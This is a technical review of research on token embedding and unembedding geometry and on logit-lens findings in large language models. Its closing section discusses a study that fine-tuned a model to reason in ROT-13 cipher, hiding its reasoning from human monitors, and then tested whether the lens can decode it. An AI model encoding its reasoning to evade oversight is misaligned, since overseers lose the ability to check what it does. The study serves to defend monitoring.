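Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to explain why the step from "king" to "queen" should be parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". They assume that tokens correspond one to one with combinations of yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token is "king" or "queen".

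They first assume the model has learned the same odds of female over male in every context that leaves gender open. The steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" then have the same dot product with the hidden state of each such context, so the two steps must agree in all the directions these states span. The odds are the same if the concepts are independent in the training text, but in real text they often aren't. For example, a passage about a medieval army makes male words more likely without fixing the gender.

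Their second argument uses contexts that fix the gender and doesn't require equal odds. "Queen" has zero probability in male contexts, and "king" has zero probability in female ones, so training keeps lengthening the difference between their output vectors, as in Zhao and colleagues' theory. Gradient descent also turns this difference towards the direction that separates the male and female hidden states by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the hidden states, so the difference between "man" and "woman" turns towards it too. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between the two differences approaches 1 if the hidden states stay fixed and training continues indefinitely on a simplified loss. In a real model, the hidden states also change during training.

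They also argue that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. This would explain why the ordinary dot product works fairly well on LLaMA-2, but not why it fails on Gemma-2B.

Zhao and colleagues' theory works from a table of tokens and contexts and doesn't assume any concepts. We can construct a text whose table gives perfectly parallel steps.

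| Token | "he is a" | "she is a" | "the throne of the" | "an ordinary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| queen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| man | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Queen" minus "king" is (−1, 1, 0, 0), and so is "woman" minus "man". "King" minus "man" is (0, 0, 1, −1), which is orthogonal to both. From the table we would expect one direction for gender and an orthogonal one for royalty. If we add a context that only "king" can follow, the cosine between the two gender differences drops to 0.82. These differences are parallel only to the extent that contexts depend on one concept at a time, which may be why analogies work much better for some relations than for others.

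Under this theory's assumptions, training also determines the ordinary angles between output vectors, even though the model's predictions don't. But LLaMA-2, with about eight tokens per dimension, doesn't meet those assumptions. Two more recent papers also propose that the geometry comes from the training text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical structure to word co-occurrence, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) points to symmetries in the statistics of language. If co-occurrence is enough to produce the hierarchy, word2vec vectors trained on the same text should have much the same hierarchy as a transformer's output vectors.

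## What the output matrices of large models encode, from 2024

Theory doesn't determine how much a trained matrix encodes, so researchers measure it by comparing the positions of token vectors with known properties of the words, such as their part of speech, their frequency or how people rate them. Many of these studies measure input embeddings, which differ from the output vectors in an untied model, so it matters which matrix a result comes from.

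### Human ratings and antonym directions

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as soft to hard. They found that three underlying scales captured most of the differences in the ratings: good to bad, strong to weak and active to passive. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in language models. They used a survey of 1,750 Americans that collected about 24 ratings for each word on each scale, and kept 28 scales and the 301 words that were single tokens.

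They turned each scale into a direction. For cruel to kind, they subtracted the vector for "cruel" from the vector for "kind", scaled the difference to length 1, and averaged it with the differences for nine similar pairs. A word's position on the scale is the cosine between its vector and this direction. In three Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights, these positions correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gave somewhat weaker results. Gemma 3 uses the same matrix for input embeddings and output vectors, so its results hold for both. The larger Llama 3 models use separate matrices, and their results hold only for the input embeddings.

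The scales also overlap in the model much as they do for people, who tend to rate soft things as kind. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the 301 words, in both the survey and the 12-billion-weight Gemma. The two sets of correlations correlated at 0.82. Many of the directions had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3 with each other, far higher than random directions in thousands of dimensions would have.

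Three combinations of scales accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across all 28. If the scales were independent, three would account for 11%, or perhaps 17% allowing for chance patterns among 301 words. In all three Gemma models, the first combination ran from bad to good, and the third roughly matched activity. The second was closer to vividness than to strength, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other. These combinations describe only the 28 scales, and describing the whole matrix may take many more dimensions.

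To test whether the overlap affects the model's answers, the researchers moved a word's vector along one scale and asked the model about another. For example, they shifted the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length, restored its original length, and asked whether the model associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". The shift also made the model more likely to choose "kind". Across pairs of scales, this side effect grew with the cosine between the two directions. It averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma and was smaller in the larger models. The test gives evidence only about input embeddings, because the output vectors of the answer words were unchanged.

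Whitening, the transformation behind the causal inner product, reduced the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlap between directions is part of the meaning, so removing it distorts the map. I think this is plausible, but whitening also magnifies directions along which tokens hardly differ, so added noise could explain some of the drop. The result also doesn't refute the causal inner product, which is meant to separate concepts that can vary independently, as softness and kindness can even though people usually associate them. The unwhitened map may be better for predicting associations, and the whitened one for changing a single concept.

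### Comparing two maps

Antonym directions test one scale at a time. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares whole maps. It lists the distances between all pairs of words in one map, lists the distances between the same pairs in another, and correlates the two lists. The second map can be very simple. For grammar, we can set the distance to 0 if two words have the same part of speech and to 1 if they don't. The toy vocabulary gives:

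| Pair | 1 minus the cosine | Part-of-speech distance |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.20 | 0 |
| dog and the | 1.45 | 1 |
| cat and the | 1.89 | 1 |

Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, compares rows two at a time to see whether both columns put them in the same order. Here two of the three comparisons agree, and the third is a tie in the last column. With the usual correction for ties, tau is 0.82, although the vectors separate the nouns from the article perfectly. The maximum is even lower when fewer word pairs share a class. If only 1% do, a perfect map scores at most 0.14, so a low score for grammar doesn't mean that the matrix encodes little grammar.

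Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, used this method to follow two untied models through training, with 153 saved versions of Pythia (12 billion weights) and 186 of OLMo (7 billion). Their main results concern input embeddings, but they report that output vectors relate similarly to meaning and grammar.

For meaning, they used two sets of human similarity ratings, SimLex-999 and WordSim-353, and the distances between GloVe vectors. For grammar, they used parts of speech, Wiktionary tags such as "transitive", and VerbNet, a database that groups verbs by the constructions they allow. As a baseline, they sorted random tokens into groups of the same sizes as the VerbNet classes.

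WordSim-353 has separate subsets for similar words, such as "car" and "truck", and for related words, such as "car" and "road". At the end of training, the distances between Pythia's input embeddings correlated at 0.56 with the ratings for similarity and only 0.21 with those for relatedness. For GloVe, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. This fits the theory that tokens end up close together if they can fill the same gaps in text, since "truck" can replace "car" in many sentences but "road" usually can't. GloVe may capture relatedness better because it adds each word's two vectors. The dot product of two such sums includes dot products between vectors from different matrices, and in word2vec these are high for words on the same topic.

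### When the structure appears

The correlation between Pythia's input embeddings and SimLex-999 nearly reached its final value within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. The embeddings' correlations with the three separate measures of grammar peaked at around 15% of training and then settled slightly lower. In OLMo, however, the correlation with parts of speech kept rising after its initial jump. In Pythia, a measure that combined parts of speech with Wiktionary tags gave the highest correlation with grammar and took longer to level off.

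The vectors kept moving long after this. The correlation between Pythia's input and output maps, which was never high, also peaked at around 15% of training and then fell. The two matrices may first learn the same broad structure and then specialise in their separate roles.

Papadimitriou and Prince found that the pairs of input embeddings that moved closest together after step 20,000 were nearly all rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos" or "qubit" and "qubits". The embeddings that moved furthest apart were mostly those of common words and fragments, such as "of" and "teasp". The map also increasingly sorted words by frequency throughout training, as measured by the correlation between distance on the map and difference in frequency rank.

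### A shared direction and a frequency direction

Frequency had already shown up in older word vectors. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the vectors in every set they tested shared a large component. In one set of skip-gram vectors, the average vector had a length of 1.25, while individual vectors had an average length of 2.32. If two vectors of average length have nothing else in common, their cosine is (1.25/2.32)², or about 0.29. After they subtracted the average, much of the remaining variation lay along about ten of the 300 dimensions, and the two strongest directions largely encoded word frequency. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy.

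Mu and Viswanath removed the average and the two or three strongest directions from published GloVe and word2vec vectors. Across seven tests of word similarity, the correlation with human ratings rose by about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. GloVe improved from 40.8 to 45.0 on SimLex-999 but fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on one small test. Scores on analogies hardly changed, probably because subtracting one vector from another already cancels most of what they share.

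The shared component varies widely among the input embeddings of transformers. In one of the two groups of models that Guha compared, the average cosine between tokens was typically between 0.1 and 0.9, while in the other it was close to zero. Nearly all the models in the first group were tied. Tied models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, so their output vectors have the same cosines. Among the six models that Shravan examined, the input embeddings of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

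A component that all output vectors share has no effect on predictions, so it isn't obvious why training would produce one. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports very similar vectors in the tied Gemma models and cites an earlier explanation that training pushes all tokens in a common direction. Plain gradient descent, however, doesn't move the average output vector, because its pushes on the tokens add up to zero. In the toy example with "dog" as the correct word, they were 0.63 for "dog", −0.61 for "cat" and −0.02 for "the". Adam, the usual training method, rescales each weight's updates by their recent size. This magnifies the tiny pushes on rare tokens, so the pushes need not cancel and the average can drift.

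The clearest evidence for a frequency direction in output vectors comes from Meta's Llama 2. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix after moving the learned normalisation weights into it. One direction was much stronger than the others, and a token's position along it closely reflected the token's frequency. In the input matrix, the strongest direction was only about twice as strong as the second.

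A language model can use such a direction to rely on token frequencies when the text gives few clues about the next word. Llama 2 lacks the learned constants that favour common tokens in GPT-2, but its hidden state can move along the frequency direction to raise the scores of common tokens and lower those of rare ones.

### Tokens that hardly occur in training

The rarest tokens hardly ever appear in the model's training text. This can happen because the vocabulary comes from a sample of text that may differ from the training text. In StarCoder2, a model for writing code, some tokens come from a single file of solutions to a word game in Swiss German dialects. GPT-2's vocabulary includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", which became well known because some models respond to it with nonsense.

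Land and Bartolo use the weights alone to find tokens that rarely or never appeared in training. They start with tokens that almost certainly never occurred, such as unused placeholders, and average their vectors in the output matrix. A token that never occurs is never the correct answer, so training only pushes its vector away from hidden states. All such tokens get similar pushes, so their vectors end up pointing in similar directions. A small angle between a token's output vector and this average therefore suggests that the token was also rare or absent in training.

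In an untied model, the length of a token's input embedding is partly a measure of how often the token occurs in training. The embedding of a token that never occurs gets no updates from prediction, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero if the training applies weight decay to unused rows. In a version of OLMo, the lengths of the input embeddings and the measures based on output vectors both tracked token frequency in training across ten orders of magnitude.

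Land and Bartolo checked the suspicious tokens with repetitive prompts that would make the models repeat almost any normal token. A token failed if its probability stayed below 1%. Of the 49,575 OLMo tokens they tested, 191 failed, and 175 of these were in the 2% ranked most suspicious based on the weights. In the most suspicious 2% for other models, 67 tokens failed in the largest GPT-2, 20 in the smallest Llama 2, and 3,161 in Gemma 2B, which has a much larger vocabulary.

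On a map of output vectors, these tokens form a cluster unrelated to their meaning. They also count as much as common words in any average or covariance over the whole vocabulary, including the covariance matrix used in the causal inner product.

Less extreme cases also affect the map. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups by frequency. In the input matrix, only the top 100 words lost all trace of their random starting positions. The distances between less frequent words still correlated with their distances before training. This is less surprising for input embeddings than it would be for output vectors, which get far more updates.

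### Frequency and spelling as other explanations

Word frequency could account for some of the matrix's apparent organization by meaning and grammar. Pronouns and articles are nearly all common, so a map that sorted words only by frequency would also partly group them by part of speech. Words for good things also tend to be more common than words for bad things, so a direction from bad to good may partly reflect frequency.

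Variant spellings of the same word dominate the lists of neighbours that Shravan compiled from input matrices. True relatives, such as "running" for "run", made up fewer than 30% of the ten nearest. Guha found clusters in which ten or more variants had the same token, such as "cat", as their nearest neighbour. The models receive only an arbitrary number for each token, not its letters, so "Cat" and "cat" are close because they occur in similar contexts, as we would expect from a map of usage. The clusters still make lists of neighbours less informative. When Guha computed "king" − "man" + "woman", "queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but not first, even with all tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women" excluded.

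The table shows which results allow for these explanations.

| Result | Matrix | Removes frequency? | Removes spelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym scales match ratings (Kozlowski and colleagues) | Input, and output in tied models | No | Mostly |
| Distances match similarity ratings (Papadimitriou and Prince) | Input, with similar results for output | No | Mostly |
| Distances match grammatical classes (Papadimitriou and Prince) | Input, with similar results for output | No | No |
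| Ratings match better without the strongest directions (Mu and Viswanath) | Word2vec and GloVe vectors | Partly | Mostly |

The comparisons with human ratings mostly rule out spelling as an explanation, because they use different words, such as "car" and "truck". Frequency is harder to rule out, and Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that their method can't separate it from the other factors. Their random baseline doesn't help, because random groups mix common and rare words in a way that real classes may not. A better baseline would use random groups with the same mix of frequencies as the real classes.

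There is some indirect evidence that frequency isn't the whole explanation. Frequency can't easily explain why Pythia's map matches ratings of similarity much better than ratings of relatedness, because "truck" has no obvious reason to be closer to "car" in frequency than "road" is. In the older word vectors, removing the directions that encode frequency improved the match with human ratings, so frequency was obscuring the structure of meaning rather than producing it. I'm fairly confident that the same is true of output vectors in large models, but these studies don't test it. The evidence for grammar is weaker, because grammatical class and frequency are closely linked.

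### Directions that the matrix barely reads

Apart from the strong frequency direction, most directions in Llama 2's unembedding matrix have fairly similar strengths, and only the last few are much weaker. A hidden state can change a lot along these weakest directions without much effect on the logits. Cancedda calls the weakest 5% "dark", by analogy with dark matter. In the version with 13 billion weights, that is 256 of the 5,120 dimensions.

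The model might use the dark directions only to discard unwanted output. To test this, Cancedda removed the dark part of the hidden states or of a layer's output and measured the loss on 405 English texts. The loss rose sharply for some layers. For example, after the feed-forward part of layer 3 (counting from 0), it stayed high until the filter let the last 5% of directions through.

This happens because an attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even if none of them is relevant. Heads in many models put the excess on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, the feed-forward part of layer 3 adds a very large, almost entirely dark vector at the first token. Heads can use this vector as a sink, and the last few layers remove it.

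Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Cancedda replaced the dark part of each hidden state with the dark part from the same position in another text. The first token is the same in every text, so only the later positions changed, and the sharp rise in loss disappeared. In the other, removing the dark part at the first token alone brought the rise in loss back. The dark directions therefore seem to matter mainly for the sink.

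Some of the more visible directions matter less. When Cancedda kept the dark directions and removed another 25% of the dimensions after layer 12, the average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. The removed directions were the weakest ones outside the dark part, so removing a different quarter might raise the loss more.

The attention sink is thus a real example of something that later layers need but the logit lens doesn't show. A very large dark vector also affects the lens indirectly, because the final normalisation then shrinks the components that determine the logits. The lens should therefore give an unusually flat probability distribution at the first token in the middle layers, whatever else that state contains.

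### Words, senses and concepts without a token

The output matrix has rows for tokens, so it has no single row for a word that the tokenizer splits into pieces. In the vocabulary that Pythia and OLMo share, about 28,000 of 50,688 rows are whole words or beginnings of words, and most of the rest are pieces that continue a word. Papadimitriou and Prince studied only whole words, and Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 59 of the 360 words in their survey because the models split them. Byte-pair encoding mostly splits rare words, so these studies cover the part of the vocabulary with the most training data, and the map may be worse for other tokens.

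A token also has only one output vector for all its senses. "Bank" has to score highly both in texts about rivers and in texts about money. Suppose "shore" is (1, 0), "loan" is (0, 1) and "bank" is (1, 1). "Bank" then has a cosine of 0.71 with both "shore" and "loan", although those two are at right angles. Its list of neighbours would mix the two senses, and its position between them would represent neither well. The matrix can't distinguish the senses, but the model can do so in its hidden states, which depend on the text.

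Many concepts have no token. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) treats each token as the region of hidden-state space where that token has the highest logit. The token with the highest logit is also the one whose vector lies closest to the hidden state if all output vectors have the same length, but not necessarily otherwise. If the vector for "dog" is stretched to (2, 4), the toy state (1, 0.5) lies closest to "cat", but "dog" has the higher logit.

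When a hidden state lies near the border between two regions, no token scores clearly higher than the rest. Mabrok calls the share of such states the expressibility gap and predicts that it grows in proportion to the threshold for a clear lead. This prediction roughly held for six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. But for small thresholds we would expect the same pattern from almost any smooth distribution of hidden states, so the result is weak evidence for a special structure of meaning.

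Mabrok also proves a lower limit on the error in covering the hidden states with a finite vocabulary, assuming they lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface. The limit is proportional to N^(−2/k), where N is the number of tokens. Mabrok estimates k at 1% to 3% of the model's dimensions, or 16 to 48 for a model with 1,600 dimensions. If k is 20, doubling the vocabulary lowers the limit by only about 7%, so adding tokens would fill the gaps very slowly.

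It is less clear that these gaps are missing concepts. After "She went home to feed the", a state halfway between "cat" and "dog" is more likely to reflect uncertainty about which pet she has than to encode an idea for which English has no word. A model can also express a concept that has no token of its own by producing several tokens in a row. Llama 2 writes "princess" as "prin" and "cess", and neither token's output vector has to encode anything about royalty.

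## Findings made with the lens: intermediate English and unspoken knowledge, from 2024

About 90% of Llama 2's training text was in English, yet the models can translate from French into Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to test whether the models pass through English on the way. Other researchers have used the lens to look for content that a model does not state, such as a secret word. Both uses treat the lens output as evidence of what a state contains, or even of what later layers use, and not just of what the model would output if it stopped early. These interpretations therefore need evidence from outside the lens, ideally from an intervention.

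### From "fleur" to "flower" to "花"

Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with an obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. Their translation prompts listed four French words with Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. In repetition prompts, the model had to copy a word, and in cloze prompts, it had to supply the missing name of something described. For Chinese, they used 139 words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so the lens gives a probability for each version directly. They also tested German, French and Russian, and dropped any word that began with the same token as its English translation.

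In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English translation had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle and fell again, and the Chinese word became more probable in the last few layers. After "fleur", for example, the lens ranked "flower" first in the middle layers and "花" first at the end. The French-to-Chinese prompts contain no English, so the model can't have copied "flower" from them. The pattern appeared in all three sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion weights, and in a Mistral model.

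Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens, because its training could hide an English stage.

The exception was the repetition of Chinese words, where Chinese rose at least as early as English. Wendler and colleagues suspect this is because all their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. Their test of Estonian counts against this explanation, because Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers when the smallest Llama 2 copied Estonian words, even though only one of the 99 words was a single token.

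### Token energy

A state can rank "flower" first even if most of it has little to do with any token. To measure this, Wendler and colleagues defined the token energy E of a hidden state h:

E² = (average squared cosine between h and the output vectors) / (average squared cosine among the output vectors)

In the toy vocabulary of "cat", "dog" and "the", the average squared cosine among the output vectors is 0.70, counting each vector's cosine with itself. For the state (1, 0.5), the average squared cosine with the output vectors is 0.81, which gives a token energy of 108%. If we add a third coordinate that is 0 for every output vector and 5 for the state, the state becomes (1, 0.5, 5). Without normalisation, its logits stay the same, but its token energy falls to 24%.

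The table shows the results for the largest Llama 2 when it translated into Chinese. Entropy measures how uncertain the lens output is, and would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

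In the middle layers, then, the lens gives a confident prediction based on a small part of the state. Wendler and colleagues conclude that these layers work in a "concept space", where a state encodes the idea of a flower along with information about the context and the target language. The last layers turn the concept into a Chinese token and discard information no longer needed for the prediction. On this view, the concepts are biased towards English, but the model does not first translate into English words and then translate those into Chinese.

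Token energy supports part of this account. It shows that much of the content of the middle states barely affects the logits, but not that this content consists of concepts. It could also include grammar, position or something like the attention sink in Llama 2's dark directions. Nor is the percentage the share of a state that can affect the logits. If the output vectors were spread evenly over all dimensions, every state would have a token energy of 100%. Llama 2's output vectors span all 8,192 dimensions, but unevenly, and a quarter of the principal components account for half of the variance.

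### Three explanations for one ranking

The same ranking can arise because the state encodes English, because a language-neutral state lies closer to English output vectors, or because English output vectors are longer. A two-dimensional example, which omits normalisation, illustrates each case. The first coordinate represents the concept of a flower and the second represents language, with positive values for English and negative values for Chinese.

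| Explanation | State | "flower" | "花" | Logit of "flower" | Logit of "花" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state encodes English | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The concept lies closer to English | (1, 0) | (2.2, 0.4) | (2, −1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| English vectors are longer | (1, 0) | (2.4, 1.2) | (2, −1) | 2.4 | 2.0 |

"Flower" ranks first in every row, but only the state in the first row contains anything English. In the second row, the two output vectors have the same length, and "flower" scores higher because its vector points more towards the concept. In the third, the two vectors make the same angle with the state, and "flower" scores higher only because its vector is longer.

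Some evidence supports the idea that translations share a concept and differ by a language direction. *When Language Representations Interact* computed the differences between the output vectors of translated words for 28 pairs of languages. For most language pairs, the difference for one word pair aligned with the average difference for the other word pairs much better than random differences did, but the alignment was weak for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

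Vector length could strongly affect a token's probability. In the largest Llama 2, output vectors have an average length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23. A vector one standard deviation above the average is therefore about 15% longer, which raises a logit of 10 to 11.5 and makes the token about 4.5 times as likely. Wendler and colleagues did not compare lengths by language, so their results do not rule out this explanation.

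Vector length may explain why "flower" scores higher than "花", but not why it scores higher than all the other English words, since a long vector only gets a high score if it points roughly the same way as the state. So even if length explains why English leads, the middle layers still contain the right concept. Scaling all output vectors to the same length and checking whether English still leads would test the length explanation.

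### Models with other main languages

If the effect comes from the training text, a model trained mostly on Chinese should show Chinese in its middle layers. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, using ordinary text instead of word lists. They gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the lens assigned a higher probability to the English translation of the next token than to the Chinese token itself. They then estimated the language of the lens output for 10,000 English and Chinese sentences in several models.

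Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, added Aya-23 and Chinese-LLaMA-2 to the models studied. Cohere trained Aya-23 on a balanced mix of languages. Chinese-LLaMA-2 is a Llama 2 model with further training on Chinese and about 20,000 tokens added to its vocabulary. The table combines the main results of both papers.

| Model | Training text | Leading language in the middle layers |
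|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Mostly English | English |
| Baichuan-2 | Mostly Chinese | Chinese |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | Llama 2's, then Chinese | Chinese |
| Aya-23 | Balanced | English, with several others active |
| BLOOM | Fairly balanced | None clear |

The results for Baichuan-2 and Chinese-LLaMA-2 show that English has no special status. They don't distinguish between the three explanations, because training on mostly Chinese text could make a model encode Chinese, move its concepts towards Chinese tokens, or lengthen the Chinese output vectors.

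BLOOM looks like better evidence for language-neutral concepts. Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, matching sentences had more similar states than unrelated ones, including in BLOOM. A model can therefore represent translations similarly without any language leading in the lens's output. The similarity between states is the stronger evidence because measuring it doesn't depend on the lens. The lack of a leading language could be a failure of the lens, which is known to work badly on BLOOM. Here its top tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

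Aya-23's results are harder to interpret. When it translated from English into Chinese, Japanese words also gained probability in layers 20 to 27. English still had the highest probability, perhaps partly because it was the source language. Trinley and colleagues attribute the rise in Japanese to the relationship between Chinese and Japanese. But the two languages share many characters, and *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applied the lens to models that reason in Japanese, didn't distinguish the two languages at the token level. The word lists for Aya-23 were designed to reduce this overlap but may not have eliminated it.

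Wu and colleagues also found a bias that favours particular words regardless of the text. They used the lens to test whether Llama 3 distinguishes who does something (the agent), who receives it (the recipient) and what it is done to (the theme). The word "agent" almost always got the highest probability of the three, even before a recipient. After they subtracted each word's average probability at each layer, the correct role ranked highest. English words may well have a similar built-in advantage over Chinese words, which the same correction would help to measure.

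### Latin letters and English function words

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the prominence of English in intermediate layers is part of a broader default. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite words from one script in another, such as Malayalam script in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. When Llama 2 rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger", the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" in layers 20 to 40, before the Devanagari letters appeared. These are pieces of the Malayalam word "kaduva" in Latin letters, and none is an English translation. Llama 3.1 also showed such pieces in its last ten layers for all five target scripts tested.

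This is hard to explain as a translation into English. The model may represent the word's sound or spelling, and the lens may then display it with the tokens that fit best, which are in Latin script. Latin-script tokens could also have an advantage because they are frequent.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) summed the lens probabilities of groups of tokens. For prompts that go from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, the share of Latin-script tokens stayed near 0.50 until layer 15 and reached 0.94 at layer 19. The total probability of English function words, such as "the", rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 at layer 33. For Russian, the share of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23, then reached 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33.

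Function words carry little content, so their rise doesn't fit the idea that a concept lies closest to the English word for it. It looks more like the model defaults to common English tokens until it switches to the target language. Some of the English may also come from the prompts.

### What the interventions support

Wu and colleagues backed up their lens readings with several kinds of intervention, unlike Wendler and colleagues and Trinley and colleagues. In one experiment, they took the difference between Llama 3's middle-layer states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's states while it continued Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the text's sentiment about as well as a vector made from Spanish or Chinese words did. The languages evidently share some representation of sentiment, but the experiment doesn't show that this representation is English, because the middle-layer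 state for "Good" may itself be language-neutral.

Another experiment used sums such as "4=1+3". The researchers used English sentences to compute a vector for the step from "three" to "two", then added it at the plus sign. At the best strength, the model wrote "4=1+2+1" or the equivalent in over 90% of 846 sums. Wu and colleagues take the extra "+1" as a sign that the intervention affected the model's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that once the model has written "4=1+2", adding "+1" is the obvious way to complete the sum, however the 2 got there. The experiment does show that a vector taken from English number words can change a digit.

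The most direct test of the lens used output vectors. Python's "range" function can take an end point alone or both a start and an end point. Wu and colleagues subtracted the output vector of "end" from that of "start" and added the difference at layer 17 of Llama 2, just after "range(". The model switched to the two-argument form in up to 67% of 159 cases. Later layers can therefore respond to content written in the directions the lens reads, at least in this piece of code.

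The interventions on script are the most precise. Gurgurov and colleagues replaced the outputs of five attention heads in Llama 3.1 during a run in Latin script with their outputs from a matching run in Devanagari. The model always switched to Devanagari when they did this for every new token, and switched in 36% of cases when they did it for the first token only. Replacing the outputs of random heads had no such effect. For the switch from Devanagari to Latin, many heads each contributed a little. This fits the idea that Latin script is the default and that other scripts need an additional signal. It does not show that the model needs the romanised pieces that appear in the lens, since the researchers did not remove them.

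*Language Defaults Before Content* also patched states from one run into another. Latin script and English began to affect the output at about layer 16, and Cyrillic and Chinese characters at about layer 24. These layers roughly match the lens results, which supports the timing of the default but doesn't explain where the default comes from.

In *When Language Representations Interact*, adding language directions systematically shifted the odds of individual tokens but gave only limited control over the generated text.

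Overall, the evidence suggests that models use representations shared across languages and biased towards the main training language, rather than translating internally into English. It is less clear how much of that bias is in the hidden states and how much in the output vectors.

### Reasoning in a cipher

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read these steps to monitor the model. Some researchers worry that training could lead models to reason in text that people can't understand. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, built an artificial case to test whether the logit lens could help decode such reasoning.

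Researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model with 70 billion weights, to reason in ROT-13 and still answer in English. ROT-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". They then gave the model 50 questions that take two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the home state of America's first woman in space, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California before answering "Sacramento". It answered 72% of the questions correctly.

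While the model wrote a word in ROT-13, the lens often showed the same word in plain English. Fang and Marks measured how much probability the lens gave to the correct English word at each layer. Results were best around layer 58 of 80. For a question about where the US president in 1905 was born, a filtered version of the layer-58 output contains the passage "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". The layer-40 output also contains "Roosevelt" and "capital", but they are hard to pick out among fragments like "autiful" and "ahoma".

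Layer 40 probably did worse because the information, though already present, was not in directions that the unembedding matrix maps well to tokens. In a separate test, Fang and Marks compared the model's states for names such as "Sally Ride" with its states during the encoded reasoning. The match with the right concept was clearest around layer 20, so the model had worked out the content well before layer 40. Layer 58 also falls within the range where Llama 2's largest model, which has 80 layers too, favoured English. By the last layers, the state has to predict pieces of ROT-13 text, so the English words fade.

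Fang and Marks reconstructed whole passages by listing the lens's top token at each position and dropping repeated words. A small Llama model rewrote the list as a readable paragraph, and a larger one scored how well the paragraph matched the true reasoning, from 0 to 10. Paragraphs from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging the logits of layers 54 to 62 hardly helped, but keeping only the layer-58 tokens whose logits passed a threshold improved the score considerably. The filter probably works because ROT-13 splits words into many tokens, so the lens is often applied in the middle of a word, where its top token is less reliable.

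The rewriting model introduced some errors. One question was about the US secretary of state in 2009. The true reasoning mentions only Hillary Clinton, and the lens output contains her name along with the fragment "Cond". The rewritten version first identifies the secretary as Condoleezza Rice, then switches to Clinton halfway through. For the question about Sally Ride, the rewriting model added the birth year 1951, which appears in neither the reasoning nor the lens output. So the rewritten version can contain knowledge from the rewriting model.

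Fang and Marks call their method unsupervised because it doesn't use the cipher to translate the text. But they used the known translation to find that layer 58 works best, and someone facing an unknown code would have to choose a layer without a known translation.

Fang and Marks did not intervene on the English content, so the experiment doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer. An intervention is less important for the narrower claim that the lens can decode the text, because the researchers could compare each decoded word with the true translation. The result may not carry over to codes that a model develops by itself. The fine-tuning data consisted of the original model's English reasoning converted into ROT-13, and the fine-tuning left the unembedding matrix unchanged, so the easiest solution may have been to keep the English reasoning in the middle layers and learn the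 cipher near the end. Fang and Marks acknowledge this and note that reinforcement learning could produce codes that map less easily onto English.

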